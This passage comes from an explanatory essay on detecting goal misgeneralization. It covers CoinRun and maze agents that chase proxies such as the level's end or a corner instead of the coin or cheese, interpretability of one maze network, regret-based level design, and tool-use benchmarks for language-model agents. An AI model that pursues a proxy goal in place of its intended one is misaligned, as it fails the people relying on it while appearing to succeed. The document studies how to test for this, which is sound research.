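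Armstrong and one of his four co-authors worked at the company Aligned AI, and the paper promotes a proprietary method called ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation) as a solution to the problem. A poor result for the standard agent makes ACE look better, which is a reason to want independent replication, although the blind policy is simple enough for anyone to check.

A tester can correct a success rate for accidents with

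corrected score = (p − b) / (1 − b)

where p is the agent's success rate and b is the blind agent's. A score of 0 means that the agent does no better than the blind one, and a score of 1 means that it always gets the coin. For the standard agent, this gives (0.5913 − 0.5550) / (1 − 0.5550), or about 0.08.

| Policy in Armstrong and colleagues' test | Coins collected | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
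| Blind policy | 55.50% | 0 |
| Standard agent | 59.13% | 0.08 |
| ACE, pursuing two candidate goals | 65.42% | 0.22 |
| ACE, after a person chose the goal | 71.70% | 0.36 |

The ACE agents had extra help, so the table doesn't compare them with the standard agent on equal terms. The method collected images from 50 levels with moved coins, without reward information, and produced two candidate reward functions, one corresponding to reaching the right-hand end and the other to getting the coin. One version of the agent pursued the average of the two. For the other, a person could identify the right candidate by comparing two pictures, and the agent then trained on it in levels with moved coins. The standard agent had no practice on such levels.

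The standard agent's advantage over the blind policy is also hard to interpret. With 50,000 test levels, a difference of 3.63 points is too large to attribute to a lucky draw of levels. But the trained agent avoids monsters and pits that would kill the blind policy, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest that it runs into more coins because it survives longer. They also show the agent jumping repeatedly against the end wall while the coin is visible behind it.

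A fairer control uses the same agent and makes the coin invisible. The agent keeps its usual skill at getting past obstacles, but any coin it collects is an accident. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) used this control in a replication of the CoinRun experiment. The agent had trained with the coin at the end of the level. When the coin was moved for the test, the agent earned nearly the same reward whether or not the coin was visible. Rewards were averaged over ten training runs, with 1,000 test episodes each.

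Langosco and colleagues also used an invisible coin as their baseline. Even their agent that had never trained with randomly placed coins missed a visible coin at a lower rate than the baseline. It may have been weakly attracted to the coin while mostly running right. Their rates cannot be compared directly with Armstrong and colleagues', because the two groups used different baselines.

### Where to put the coin

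The blind agent's success rate also determines how much a tester can learn from each trial. Suppose a coin-seeking agent would get a moved coin 95% of the time (an invented figure) and a blind one 55.5% of the time, as in Armstrong and colleagues' test. Collecting the coin then has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.555, or 1.7, in favour of the coin-seeker. Missing it has a ratio of 0.05/0.445, or 0.11, which is much stronger evidence that the agent is blind.

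Success is more informative when the coin is somewhere a blind agent rarely reaches. If the coin is on a side ledge that a blind agent reaches only 10% of the time, collecting it has a ratio of 9.5. The tester should check that a capable agent can get to the ledge, for example by training a separate agent with coins there.

Repeated trials also give more evidence here than in a reskinning test, where one trained invariance can explain every pass. When each level has a new layout and a new coin position, a blind agent's accidental successes are roughly independent. Even with a ratio of 1.7 per coin, collecting ten coins in a row would favour the coin-seeker over the blind agent by about 216 to 1.

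But collecting those ten coins is evidence only that the agent doesn't ignore the coin. An agent that goes to anything round and gold would collect them just as reliably as one that seeks coins. To tell the two apart, the tester would have to add a round, gold object that gives no reward.

### How far the goal has to move in training

Shah and colleagues also varied the coin's position during training. Unlike Langosco and colleagues' agents, theirs had memory and used a learning algorithm called V-MPO. Placing the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the training levels was enough for the agents to learn to collect it anywhere in the level.

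Langosco and colleagues got a less encouraging result with Procgen's Maze game, in which a mouse looks for cheese. During training, they always put the cheese in the top right corner. When they later put it in random places, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner. They then trained more agents with the cheese placed randomly within a region around that corner, using regions from 1 to 16 squares across.

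With larger regions, the agents got better at finding cheese anywhere in the maze, but they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. Langosco and colleagues found this somewhat surprising, because even in training, heading for the corner no longer led exactly to the cheese.

One possible reason is that a mouse heading for the corner still gets close to the cheese when the region is small. The difference from CoinRun might also come from the camera. According to Cobbe and colleagues, the original CoinRun always keeps the character at the centre of the picture, so a coin just ahead of the character looks much the same anywhere in the level. The maze agent sees the maze from a fixed viewpoint, so cheese in the bottom left appears in a part of the picture where it never appeared in training. Neither experiment tested these explanations.

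A judge should therefore ask where the goal could be during training, not just whether its position was random. "Randomised goal position" could mean anywhere in the level or within a few squares of one corner. A test with the goal inside the trained region would give little evidence about whether the agent can pursue it elsewhere.

### A yellow gem and a red line

Features other than position can also accompany a goal. In a second maze test, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line. The line was in a random place in each maze, so the agent could not use position as a proxy, but its colour and shape always went together.

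Each test maze contained a yellow gem, which had the familiar colour, and a red diagonal line, which had the familiar shape. The agent went to the gem 89% of the time (n = 102), not counting cases where it had to cross the red line to get there. It also occasionally got stuck in a corner.

Whether the agent was wrong depends on what its designer wanted. If the designer wanted it to collect lines, this is goal misgeneralization, but a designer who wanted it to collect yellow things would have used the same training levels. In this unusual case, recolouring the object in training would have helped, because colour was the proxy.

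The test could separate the two features only because each object had one of them. A tester who had offered a yellow line and a red gem would have seen the agent choose the yellow line without learning which feature attracted it. For other goals too, if a tester suspects that an agent is following a particular feature, the test should include that feature without the intended goal, and the intended goal without that feature.

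### Collecting keys for their own sake

The fourth experiment was about a subgoal. Langosco and colleagues adapted its game, *Keys and Chests*, from Procgen's Heist. The agent moves through a maze, picking up keys and using them to open chests. Opening a chest uses up one key and earns a reward, but picking up a key earns nothing.

In training, there were twice as many chests as keys. In a maze with three keys and six chests, for example, the agent can open only three chests and needs every key to open them. An agent whose goal is to collect keys will score well if it also opens the chests it comes across.

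In testing, there were twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it tried to reach the keys in its inventory, which the game displays in the top right corner of the screen, and spent the rest of the episode on this instead of opening the remaining chests.

Langosco and colleagues describe the agent's goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They suggest that it learned to value keys partly because it came across them more often than it earned rewards, so collecting keys provided a more frequent training signal.

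This test changed only the numbers of keys and chests, which looked and worked as before. Testers can do something similar with any resource that was scarce in training. If the agent collects the resource only as a means to its goal, it should stop once it has enough.

An agent with a single drive to succeed should pass this test easily if it has understood what earns the reward. It would pick up as many keys as it needed and open the chests. The tested agent's habit of chasing inventory icons is especially hard to explain as an attempt to succeed. A learned attraction to anything that looks like a key would easily explain it.

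### Two targets in one agent

In CoinRun, running past the coin is consistent with at least two proxy goals, moving right and reaching the wall at the end. Langosco and colleagues separated these by letting the character walk through the wall. An agent trying to be at the wall should stop there or come back. Theirs kept moving right through the wall every time it got there (n = 114).

They also compared the critic's estimates of future reward on 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. Maps of the pixels that influenced the estimates highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin.

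With the permeable wall, the critic's value estimate was highest when the character was just to the left of the wall, but the policy moved the character past that point. The policy and the critic had learned different proxies for the coin, since the policy had learned to move right while the critic had learned to assign high value to the wall.

This is evidence against that agent having a single goal. PPO uses the critic's estimates to train the policy, and in this network the two also share image-processing layers. If training had produced one representation of success that both used, their outputs should have been consistent about whether to stay at the wall. They were consistent in training only because the wall was solid, so an agent that moved as far right as possible ended up next to it.

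One could reasonably object that the finished agent has only one goal, moving right, and that the critic is left over from training. The critic helps train the policy but doesn't choose actions, and a developer can discard it when training ends. The critic's training also never covered the area beyond the wall, so its lower estimates there may be errors rather than evidence of a goal.

The objection can save the claim that the policy has one simple goal, but that goal would be to move in a particular direction, which doesn't support the claim that the agent has a unified drive to succeed. Such an agent would need some way to judge whether things are going well, and the only estimate of this that training explicitly built into this network conflicts with the policy's behavior.

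### What one maze agent represents internally

Behavioural tests don't show what happens inside an agent that sometimes goes for the cheese and sometimes for the corner. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined one of Langosco and colleagues' maze networks to find out. The network had 3.5 million parameters and had trained with the cheese at random positions in the top right 5-by-5 block.

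The test used mazes with a *decision square*, where the route to the cheese separates from the route to the corner. These mazes have no loops, so only one direct route connects any two squares. A mouse that heads straight for the corner cannot pick up the cheese by accident, which avoids much of the problem with blind agents in CoinRun.

In 5,239 of these mazes, with the cheese outside its training region, the mouse reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. Mini and colleagues then tried to predict when it would do so. Always predicting "cheese" would be right 71.4% of the time. A statistical model that used three distances was right 82.4% of the time:

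- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top right corner
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese.

The mouse was more likely to go for the cheese when each distance was shorter. Mini and colleagues take this dependence on the situation as evidence that the mouse had several context-dependent goals.

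The effect of the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese is the most revealing, if it is real. The mouse can't walk through walls, so an efficient cheese-seeker would consider only the number of steps. Mini and colleagues suggest that seeing the cheese nearby triggers the mouse's pursuit of it. The evidence for the distance effect is modest. Leaving that distance out of the model lowered its accuracy only from 82.4% to 81.7%, and the expected effect was absent in 4 of the 13 networks they checked.

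They also looked inside the network for a representation of the cheese's location. About halfway through, the network has 128 *channels*, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers that corresponds roughly to a map of the maze. They picked out by eye 11 channels in which the numbers were high where the cheese was.

To check whether the network used these channels to locate the cheese, the researchers replaced the channels' values with values from another maze. Across 200 mazes, the most likely action at the decision square changed in 11% of cases when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and in 40% when it was in a different place. The channels seem to affect the mouse's choice mainly through the cheese's location, although the 11% shows that they also carry other information.

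Mini and colleagues could redirect the mouse by raising a single number in one channel, out of 32,768 numbers at that stage of the network. The mouse often went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. This worked less well for targets far from the route to the top right corner. Changing all 11 channels worked slightly better. Moving the real cheese worked better still, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese.

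Another experiment affected the two goals separately. The researchers ran the network on a maze with and without cheese and calculated the difference in its internal activity. When they subtracted this difference during play, the mouse became much less likely to turn towards the cheese, and often behaved as if it could not see it. They calculated a similar difference for the top right corner, and adding it made the mouse more likely to go there. Making both changes at once produced both effects.

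The opposite changes did not work. Adding the cheese difference did not make the mouse seek cheese more, and subtracting the corner difference did not make it avoid the corner. The researchers could partly control the agent's goals but could not fully explain how it chose between them.

The network represents where the cheese is, and changing that representation sends the mouse to a new place by a suitable route, so the mouse has more than a habit of turning left at a certain kind of junction. But the network also has a separate tendency to go to the corner, and the layout of the maze affects which one the mouse follows. These experiments give no evidence of a more general goal that both tendencies serve. The results therefore do not fit a simple division between habits and a general drive.

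Mini and colleagues suggest that policy networks in general may be best understood as having several context-dependent goals, which is a lot to conclude from a detailed study of one network. The narrower finding is still useful to testers because it suggests that an agent that reaches the goal in most test levels may be pursuing it only under certain conditions. Testers should record where the agent fails as well as how often, and check whether distance, visibility or some other feature predicts the failures.

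### Seeking coins is less than wanting to succeed

All these agents are small networks that play simple games. They show that goal misgeneralization happens and how to detect it, but we can't infer from them how often it happens in much larger systems, or whether such systems also tend to have several local goals.

Even a perfect score with moved coins would show only that an agent has a goal about coins. Langosco and colleagues trained some of their agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels, which favored learning that goal.

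Failing the test also doesn't prove that an agent lacks a unified success drive. An agent with such a drive would run past the moved coin too if it had concluded from its training that success meant reaching the end of the level. It would have little chance to correct the mistake in CoinRun, because Langosco and colleagues' agent has no memory and its only input is the picture on the screen. The test shows that the agent isn't pursuing the coin, but not whether it would change its target if it learned that the target was wrong.

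To test for a general drive, an experimenter has to change what leads to success and give the agent a way to find out about the change. Another experiment by Shah and colleagues comes closer to this. An agent in a 3D world had to visit coloured spheres in the correct order, which changed from episode to episode. It could see the rewards it had received so far, which were positive for correct spheres and negative for incorrect ones. In training, an expert partner visited the spheres in the correct order, and the agent learned to follow the partner.

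Shah and colleagues then replaced the expert with a partner that always chose a wrong order. The agent kept following its partner and collected more and more penalties, although it could have noticed the negative rewards and looked for the right order itself. It still moved skilfully around obstacles, so it had not stopped working altogether.

This result is more direct evidence against a unified success drive than an agent running past a coin, because this agent had evidence that its approach was failing and did not act on it. But the result comes from a single agent, whose training had taught it to rely on its partner. An agent might also notice the penalties but be unable to work out the correct order, so anyone repeating the experiment should first check that the agent can find the order without a partner.

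## Compare training runs that vary appearance and goal separately

A developer who controls the training can train several agents, changing one thing at a time between them, and see which change affects the goal the agent learns. Studies of training variety often increase the number of training environments instead, which tends to change the scenery, the layouts and the placement of the goal together, and then credit any gain to diversity in general.

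*Agent-World* (2026), for example, studies language-model agents that learn to use software tools. Increasing the number of training environments from zero to 1,978 raised their average score across four test domains from 18.4% to 38.5%, and the paper attributes the early gains mainly to environment diversity. But a new environment can bring new wording, new tools and new conditions for success, and the overall gain doesn't show which of these helped. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) also credits diversity, but one of its comparisons sets 25,000 real programming problems against 20,000 synthetic ones of four kinds, so the problems differed in source as well as variety.

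Separating the changes can lead to a different conclusion. *PhantomEnvironments* (2026) varied three features of its agents' training questions: how many linked facts the agent had to follow, whether it had to compare items, and whether extra constraints narrowed the answer. Training on linked facts alone transferred to real tasks at least as well as training that added either of the other features. With constraints added, agents learned to paste whole questions into the search tool instead of breaking them into steps, which hurt transfer.

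For anyone interpreting a reskinning test, the two things to separate are appearance and goal placement.

### Why ordinary training can tolerate a proxy goal

Ordinary training draws levels from a fixed mix and optimises for average reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this can leave a proxy goal in place if distinguishing levels, where pursuing the proxy reduces reward, are rare enough.

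Suppose a mouse trains on 10,000 mazes and earns a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese. The cheese is in the top left corner in 9,900 of them and somewhere else in the other 100. A mouse that always gets the cheese averages 1. A mouse that always goes to the corner, and never comes across the cheese by accident, averages 0.99. Training rarely finds the best possible policy, and if it can stop anywhere within 0.02 of the best average, it could produce either mouse. If a tester later moves the cheese out of the corner in every maze, the mouse that goes to the corner will average 0, while the mouse that gets the cheese will still average 1.

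In the general version, α is the share of distinguishing levels, and ε is the training error, or how far below the best average score training may stop. Each level is scored from 0 to 1, so failing every distinguishing level lowers the average by at most α. If α ≤ ε, some policy therefore pursues the proxy in every level and still scores within ε of the best average. The theorem shows only that training could end with such a policy. Whether it does depends partly on which goal the network learns more easily, which the theorem does not model.

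Repainting the mazes would leave α at 1%. It could also make the problem worse if the varied scenery raised ε by making the task harder to learn.

### Thresholds in three maze games

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in three games on a 13-by-13 grid. They varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from zero to 10%, also tried 100% for comparison, and then tested the agents on distinguishing levels. The last column gives the approximate share at which agents trained with domain randomization pursued the intended goal.

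| Game | Ordinary level | Distinguishing level | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Cheese in the top left corner | Cheese in a random place | 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Cheese and dish on the same square | Cheese and dish placed separately | 1% |
| Keys and Chests | 3 keys and 10 chests | 10 keys and 3 chests | 10% |

With smaller shares, the agents still did well on ordinary levels. On distinguishing levels, they scored badly on the real reward but well on the proxy, which points to goal misgeneralization.

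The problem occurred despite random walls and a random starting square in every level. The experiment provides little evidence about scenery, though, because the agents saw only grids of yes-or-no values marking the walls, the mouse and the objects.

The thresholds are specific to these games. In CoinRun, moving the coin in just 2% of levels made a large difference. The thresholds also depend on how the game displays the proxy. In Cheese on a Dish, the researchers marked the dish's position on six grids and the cheese's on one, to make the dish easier to learn. When they marked the dish on only one grid, domain randomization was fairly robust even with small shares of distinguishing levels. A developer can therefore affect which goal the agent learns by making the proxy more or less conspicuous in the observations.

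Longer training also helped a little in that game, as expected if it reduces ε. When 0.1% of the training levels were distinguishing levels, agents gradually stopped pursuing the dish after 200 million steps. With smaller shares, they still pursued it even after 1.5 billion steps.

### Choosing levels by regret

A training algorithm can also look for the rare levels and use them more often. *Regret-based environment design* does this by choosing levels on which the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. In symbols, the regret of policy π on level θ is

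G(π; θ) = max_π′ V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

where V is the expected total reward. In the example, the mouse that goes to the corner has a regret of 0 on the 9,900 ordinary mazes and 1 on the other 100. An algorithm that picks levels with high regret would train it almost entirely on those 100, where going to the corner earns nothing.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this works under ideal conditions. If an agent's worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest possible, its score is within ε of the best possible on any mix of levels that the algorithm could have chosen. The proof relies on the fact that an agent that can see the whole level could, in principle, have zero regret on every level. The algorithm must also have access to distinguishing levels, and the reward must be correct on them, but the developer doesn't have to know what the proxy is.

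The guarantee weakens if the agent cannot see everything it needs. Two levels might look identical but require opposite actions, so no agent can do well on both. An algorithm that maximises regret may keep choosing such levels even though the agent has nothing more to learn from them. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) show in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* that learning can stall this way, and propose a method that keeps improving the agent on other levels.

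In practice, the best possible score is usually unknown. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020) estimates it by training a second agent on the same levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues mainly estimated regret by subtracting the agent's current average score from the highest score achieved so far on the level. In an invented example, a mouse averages 0.1 on a maze with moved cheese but once ran into the cheese and scored 0.9. The estimated regret is 0.8, so the algorithm keeps the maze. If no attempt had ever reached the cheese, the estimate would be zero, and the algorithm would discard the maze even though the mouse needed to train on it.

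They tried two algorithms. The simpler one, a form of *prioritized level replay* (PLR), samples levels from the ordinary mix, stores the 4,096 with the highest estimated regret, and trains the agent on those. The other, ACCEL, also makes small random edits to stored levels, such as moving a wall, and keeps the edited versions that have high regret. In the main experiments, ACCEL's edits could create new distinguishing levels from existing ones but not from ordinary levels.

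In Cheese in the Corner, both algorithms led to the intended goal with 1% distinguishing levels, while domain randomization needed 10%. When the researchers gave ACCEL the exact best score for each level, it was robust in all three games, even when only one level in 100,000 was distinguishing. The two algorithms took about twice as long to run as domain randomization.

But in Keys and Chests, ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than domain randomization. Distinguishing levels in that game have few chests, so an agent is unlikely to get a high score on one by chance, which made the regret estimates misleading. When the mix contained no distinguishing levels, neither algorithm could find any, although ACCEL did once the researchers allowed edits that moved the cheese. Maps of individual agents' performance in one maze also showed cheese positions where the agent did badly.

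Choosing levels with low scores instead of high regret does not work. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried it in Cheese in the Corner, about 80% of the stored levels for most training mixes were mazes in which the mouse could not reach the cheese.

Regret remains hard to estimate for larger systems. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) notes that exact regret is intractable for many complex tasks, and that finding difficult levels by sampling gets harder as environments grow. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) instead chooses levels by *learnability*, p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate. This favours levels the agent sometimes solves. If a mouse never gets the cheese on levels where it has been moved, p is 0 on those levels, so learnability would rank them last. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note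 that nobody has studied learnability in connection with goal misgeneralization.

### A two-by-two design

These mazes had no scenery, and Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun experiment had no agents trained with fixed scenery, so neither can separate the effects of appearance and goal placement. A developer can separate them by training four groups of agents in CoinRun. Two groups see a single visual theme and two see many. Within each pair, one group trains with the coin always at the end of the level, and the other trains with it in random places.

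Everything else should stay the same, including the reward, the network, the variety of layouts and the amount of training. For example, *Rethinking Camera Choice* (2026), a study of robots with fisheye cameras, kept the total at 200 demonstrations regardless of the number of scenes, so a gain from more scenes could not come from more data.

Each agent then takes two tests. The reskinning test uses new scenery but keeps the coin at the end. The moved-coin test puts the coin in new places but uses the one theme that all four groups trained on. The table gives moved-coin scores, corrected so that a blind agent gets 0. All the numbers are invented.

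| Scenery in training | Coin in training | Reskinning test | Moved-coin test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | At the end | 34 | 4 |
| Varied | At the end | 90 | 6 |
| Fixed | Random | 40 | 78 |
| Varied | Random | 92 | 90 |

The developer measures the effect of scenery on a test by comparing varied with fixed scenery for each coin placement, then averaging the two differences. On the reskinning test, the differences are 56 and 52 points, an average of 54. On the moved-coin test, they are 2 and 12, an average of 7. Random coin placement raises the reskinning score by an average of 4 points and the moved-coin score by 79.

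The full table shows that nearly all of the rise in the moved-coin score, from 4 in the first group to 90 in the last, came from moving the coin. A developer who had trained only those two groups might have credited the rise to diversity.

The *interaction* is how much one factor's effect changes when the other factor changes. On the moved-coin test, varied scenery adds 2 points if the coin is always at the end in training and 12 points if its position varies, so the interaction is 10 points. Scenery may help more in the second case because the agent gets better at recognising the coin. The interaction on the reskinning test is −4 points, which may only mean that scores near 100 have little room to rise.

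The second row is the most useful for judging reskinning tests. These agents trained with varied scenery but had no reason to prefer the coin to the end of the level. If they scored 40 on the moved-coin test instead of 6, the varied scenery would have affected their goal as well as their perception, which would be evidence that randomization favours more general goals.

### Keep appearance independent of the goal

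The scenery has to vary independently of the goal's position. If the coin were always on the left in forests and on the right in caves, the agent could use the background to decide where to go.

Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) demonstrate this in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* with robots that follow written instructions. They trained a robot on one instruction with the camera in one position and on a second instruction with the camera in another. When they gave it the second instruction with the camera in the first position, it carried out the first instruction. In a simulation, they increased the number of camera positions from 2 to 10 but gave each task its own position. Success on new pairings of task and camera position fell to zero.

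They measure the link between camera and task with normalised mutual information, which is 0 if the camera position gives no help in predicting the task and 1 if it predicts the task perfectly. For two equal batches of data with no tasks or camera positions in common, it equals

4 / (C + 4)

where C is the total entropy, in bits, of the tasks and camera positions within each batch. With one task and one camera position per batch, C is 0 and the result is 1. With four equally common tasks and four camera positions per batch, each contributes 2 bits, so C is 8 and the result is 1/3. More variety within the batches weakens the link, but removing it requires overlap between them.

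On the real robot, the researchers added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both positions. Success on the swapped pairings rose from 20% to 75%. Adding artificially generated views from the other camera position instead raised it to 55%, so changing appearance did help here, where the proxy was part of the appearance.

Some interactions between changes may be small enough to ignore. In *Decomposing the Generalization Gap in Imitation Learning for Visual Robotic Manipulation*, Xie, Lee and colleagues (2023) tested simulated robots on pairs of changes, such as new lighting with a new table texture. For 16 of 21 pairs, the success rate was within 6% of the rate for the harder change alone. But they made these changes at test time and were not trying to separate an intended goal from a proxy, so their results don't show that scenery and goal placement act separately in training.

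### Choices that spoil the comparison

The four groups may differ in skill. When the coin is placed randomly, many CoinRun levels end early, so the agent gets less practice with the later obstacles. It might then miss moved coins because it falls into pits. The developer should test all four groups on the same ordinary levels and compare saved versions that have similar success rates on them. Choosing versions by their moved-coin scores would bias the result. The developer should also report the comparison at equal training time, because extra training can change the goal, as it did in Cheese on a Dish.

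An agent's skill includes being able to see the objects. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) re-examined the maze in which Langosco and colleagues' agent preferred a yellow gem to a red line. Shrinking the picture for the agent had made lines invisible about half the time, but gems only about a fifth of the time, so the agent may have preferred the gem partly because it was easier to see. Ramanauskas and Şimşek redesigned the objects to remove this difference, and most of their agents still strongly preferred the gem.

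Using too few training runs can also give misleading results. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed, which set the network's starting weights and the training levels. Many agents then preferred a green line to a yellow gem, while others preferred the gem. Yellow on a screen is a mixture of red and green, and the agents had apparently learned to detect it through different colour channels. Even a precise measurement of one agent's preference, taken over a thousand test levels, can't show what another run of the same training would produce.

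Suppose the moved-coin scores within each group have a standard deviation of 20 points (another invented number). With five runs per group, the standard error is about 9 points for the average effect of coin placement and 18 for the interaction. The 79-point effect would be obvious, but the 10-point interaction could easily be due to chance. With 100 runs per group, the standard errors would fall to 2 and 4. Ramanauskas and Şimşek could train that many agents because they used a simplified maze, which cut the GPU time per run from 40 hours to 40 minutes. Even so, some behaviours appeared in only one of 512 agents.

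The test levels should not come from the generator that made the training levels, or the groups trained on varied levels will already have practised on levels like those in the test. Xie and colleagues divided their 162 textures equally between training and testing. The developer should divide coin positions too, for example by placing coins on side ledges only in the test. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' main tests used the same generator as the rare distinguishing levels in training. Their thresholds therefore show when an agent learns from a rare signal, but are weaker evidence about whether the goal extends to new kinds of level.

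The design separates only the proxies that the developer thought of, and few people would have listed "whatever is bright in the green channel" as a rival to "the yellow line". A developer can look for unexpected proxies by running a regret search on the finished agents, which looks for levels where they move skilfully but score far below the best possible. Whatever those levels have in common is a candidate for the next factor to vary.

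## Apply the tests to language-model agents

A language-model agent is a large language model that acts by calling tools, such as a search engine, a calendar or a command line. Its observation consists of text from the user's request, the names and descriptions of the tools, and whatever the tools return. A tester can reskin a task by paraphrasing the request, renaming the tools or changing the interface, for example by returning results as a table instead of a list.

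Testers can more easily change the task by accident when they vary text. Repainting a CoinRun level can't change what earns the reward, but a language-model agent reads its goal in the request, so a careless paraphrase can alter the goal. "Find a cheap flight" does not mean the same as "find the cheapest flight". Renaming a tool can also remove information the agent needs. If a tester renames "delete_file" to "tool_7" and leaves the description vague, the agent can no longer tell what the tool does, and the tester can't infer anything about its goals from a failure.

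### An incomplete training record

For most language models, a judge cannot fully list the trained invariances. Developers first *pretrain* a model on a huge collection of text in which people make the same requests in many ways, with typos, slang and odd formatting. This variety works like data augmentation that nobody designed or can list. Developers then do *post-training*, which often includes reinforcement learning on tasks, and they rarely disclose the data.

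A judge should assume that the agent has practiced on paraphrases of almost any ordinary request. So for paraphrases, *q* (the chance that heuristics are broad enough to pass as reliably as a drive would) starts close to 1, and even a perfect record can hardly raise the odds that the agent has a drive.

Knowing how many environments a developer used does not help much either. Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, point out that people use "environment scaling" for collecting more attempts at the same tasks, for adding tasks under the same rules, and for building environments with new rules. They propose to count two environments E and E′ as different only if an agent could notice the difference:

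d(E, E′) = sup_π D[P(z₁, …, z_H | π, E), P(z₁, …, z_H | π, E′)]

Here z_t is the observation, action and feedback at step t, and D is a distance between probability distributions. The supremum is over a chosen set of policies, so the formula uses the policy that best reveals the difference within H steps.

Taken literally, this measure is above zero even if an environment's help page has only been reworded, because the agent reads different text. Giving the agent a new goal under the same rules does not count as a new environment. Zhang and colleagues probably have larger changes in mind, but a judge who hears that an agent trained in a thousand environments should still ask whether the conditions for success varied. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) note in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* that methods for evaluating the diversity of environments remain under-researched.

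### Which changes trouble tool-using models

*AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on altered versions of 199 short tasks, each with a known correct tool call. The models have between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, apart from OpenAI's o4-mini, whose size is not public. None is among the strongest models of 2026. The researchers based the 22 kinds of change on bug reports and published studies of tool-calling failures, and sorted them into four categories.

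| Category | What changes | Typical loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Observation (4 kinds) | Typos or paraphrases in the request, or reworded descriptions of tools and their parameters | Under 5 points for every model |
| Action (6 kinds) | An extra tool with the same name as the right one, or a similar but wrong tool | Mostly 10 to 20 points |
| "Reward" (6 kinds) | Misleading names and descriptions that suggest a tool is cheap or fast | About 40 points |
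| Transition (6 kinds) | The first tool call returns an error | About 30 points |

The observation changes are the closest to an ordinary reskinning test, and they barely distinguish between models. Small chat models without reinforcement learning on tool use coped as well as the rest. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct lost 4.0 points and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct lost 0.9, while o4-mini lost 4.9. Each figure could be off by 7 or 8 points either way, which is too imprecise to rank the models. A tester who doubts that a model with 1.5 billion parameters has a unified success drive should conclude that agents without such a drive can also pass this test.

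Despite its name, the "reward" category changes the text that describes the tools. The reward and the correct tool call stay the same. A wrong tool might get a name ending in "Fast", while the right one gets a misleading description. The most common failure was choosing a tool whose name suggested efficiency even though its description listed a higher cost.

That failure looks like a heuristic triggered by a word in the name. But a false description could also fool an agent that wanted to succeed, so the failures are ambiguous. Passing the test also differs from finding a moved coin, because the goal has not moved.

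### A retry habit that transfers

Zhou and colleagues also ran a held-out test. Their training method, ToolRL-DR, applies domain randomization, a technique from robotics, to tool use. They started with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a chat model with 3 billion parameters, and trained it by reinforcement learning on nearly 4,000 samples, each containing one of the 16 observation, action or "reward" changes. They compared the result with a public model, here called ToolRL-Clean, which was trained from the same starting model with the same code but on unaltered samples. Neither training set included runtime errors.

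In the runtime-error test, the first tool call fails whatever the model does, for example by timing out or returning malformed data. The model then gets another turn and earns full marks if it makes the correct call. These errors lowered accuracy by 31.5 points for ToolRL-Clean and 23.1 points for the randomized model. Randomized training, which included no runtime errors, therefore reduced this loss by about 27%.

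Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the randomized model retrying more persistently. ToolRL-Clean made no second call in 47.0% of its failed trials, often telling the user to try again later, compared with 34.2% for the randomized model. The randomized model also had fewer failures, so counts give a clearer comparison than these percentages.

| Outcome of 1,194 trials with errors | ToolRL-Clean | Randomized model |
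|---|---|---|
| Correct second call | 386 | 492 |
| Wrong second call | 428 | about 462 |
| No second call | 380 | about 240 |

The randomized model gave up in about 140 fewer trials. That produced 106 more successes but also about 34 more wrong calls, as one would expect from a model that retries more often without always choosing correctly.

A broadened heuristic could explain this transfer. The agent might have learned to call a tool again whenever the last step produced nothing usable, and practice with confusing tools could have extended this habit to errors. An agent can follow the habit without any idea of what success is. The scoring also rewards the habit, since a correct second call earns full marks after all six kinds of error. One of these is an authorisation error, after which a real system would probably refuse an identical call again. An agent can therefore do better on a kind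 of problem that its reinforcement learning left out, without having a general goal.

The randomized training may not have taught the model a new habit. Runtime errors lowered the original Qwen model's score by only 23.7 points, almost the same drop as for the randomized model. With errors present, the original model was right 37.1% of the time, ToolRL-Clean 32.3% and the randomized model 41.2%. Ordinary tool training seems to have weakened the model's response to errors, and randomized training may have helped as much by avoiding that damage as by adding anything. The errors were also new only to the last stage of training, since Qwen's pretraining text almost certainly included programmers discussing time-outs and advising one another to retry.

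Another comparison separates practice from transfer more directly. ToolRL-Clean was right 18.8% of the time when tool descriptions were misleading. A model trained only on the observation and action changes reached 23.0%. When Zhou and colleagues included misleading descriptions in a training set of the same size, accuracy rose to 30.3%. Of the 11.5-point gain, 4.2 points came without practice on misleading descriptions and the other 7.3 required it. A tester who saw only the last model might have credited the whole gain to general robustness.

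### Training in one environment and testing in another

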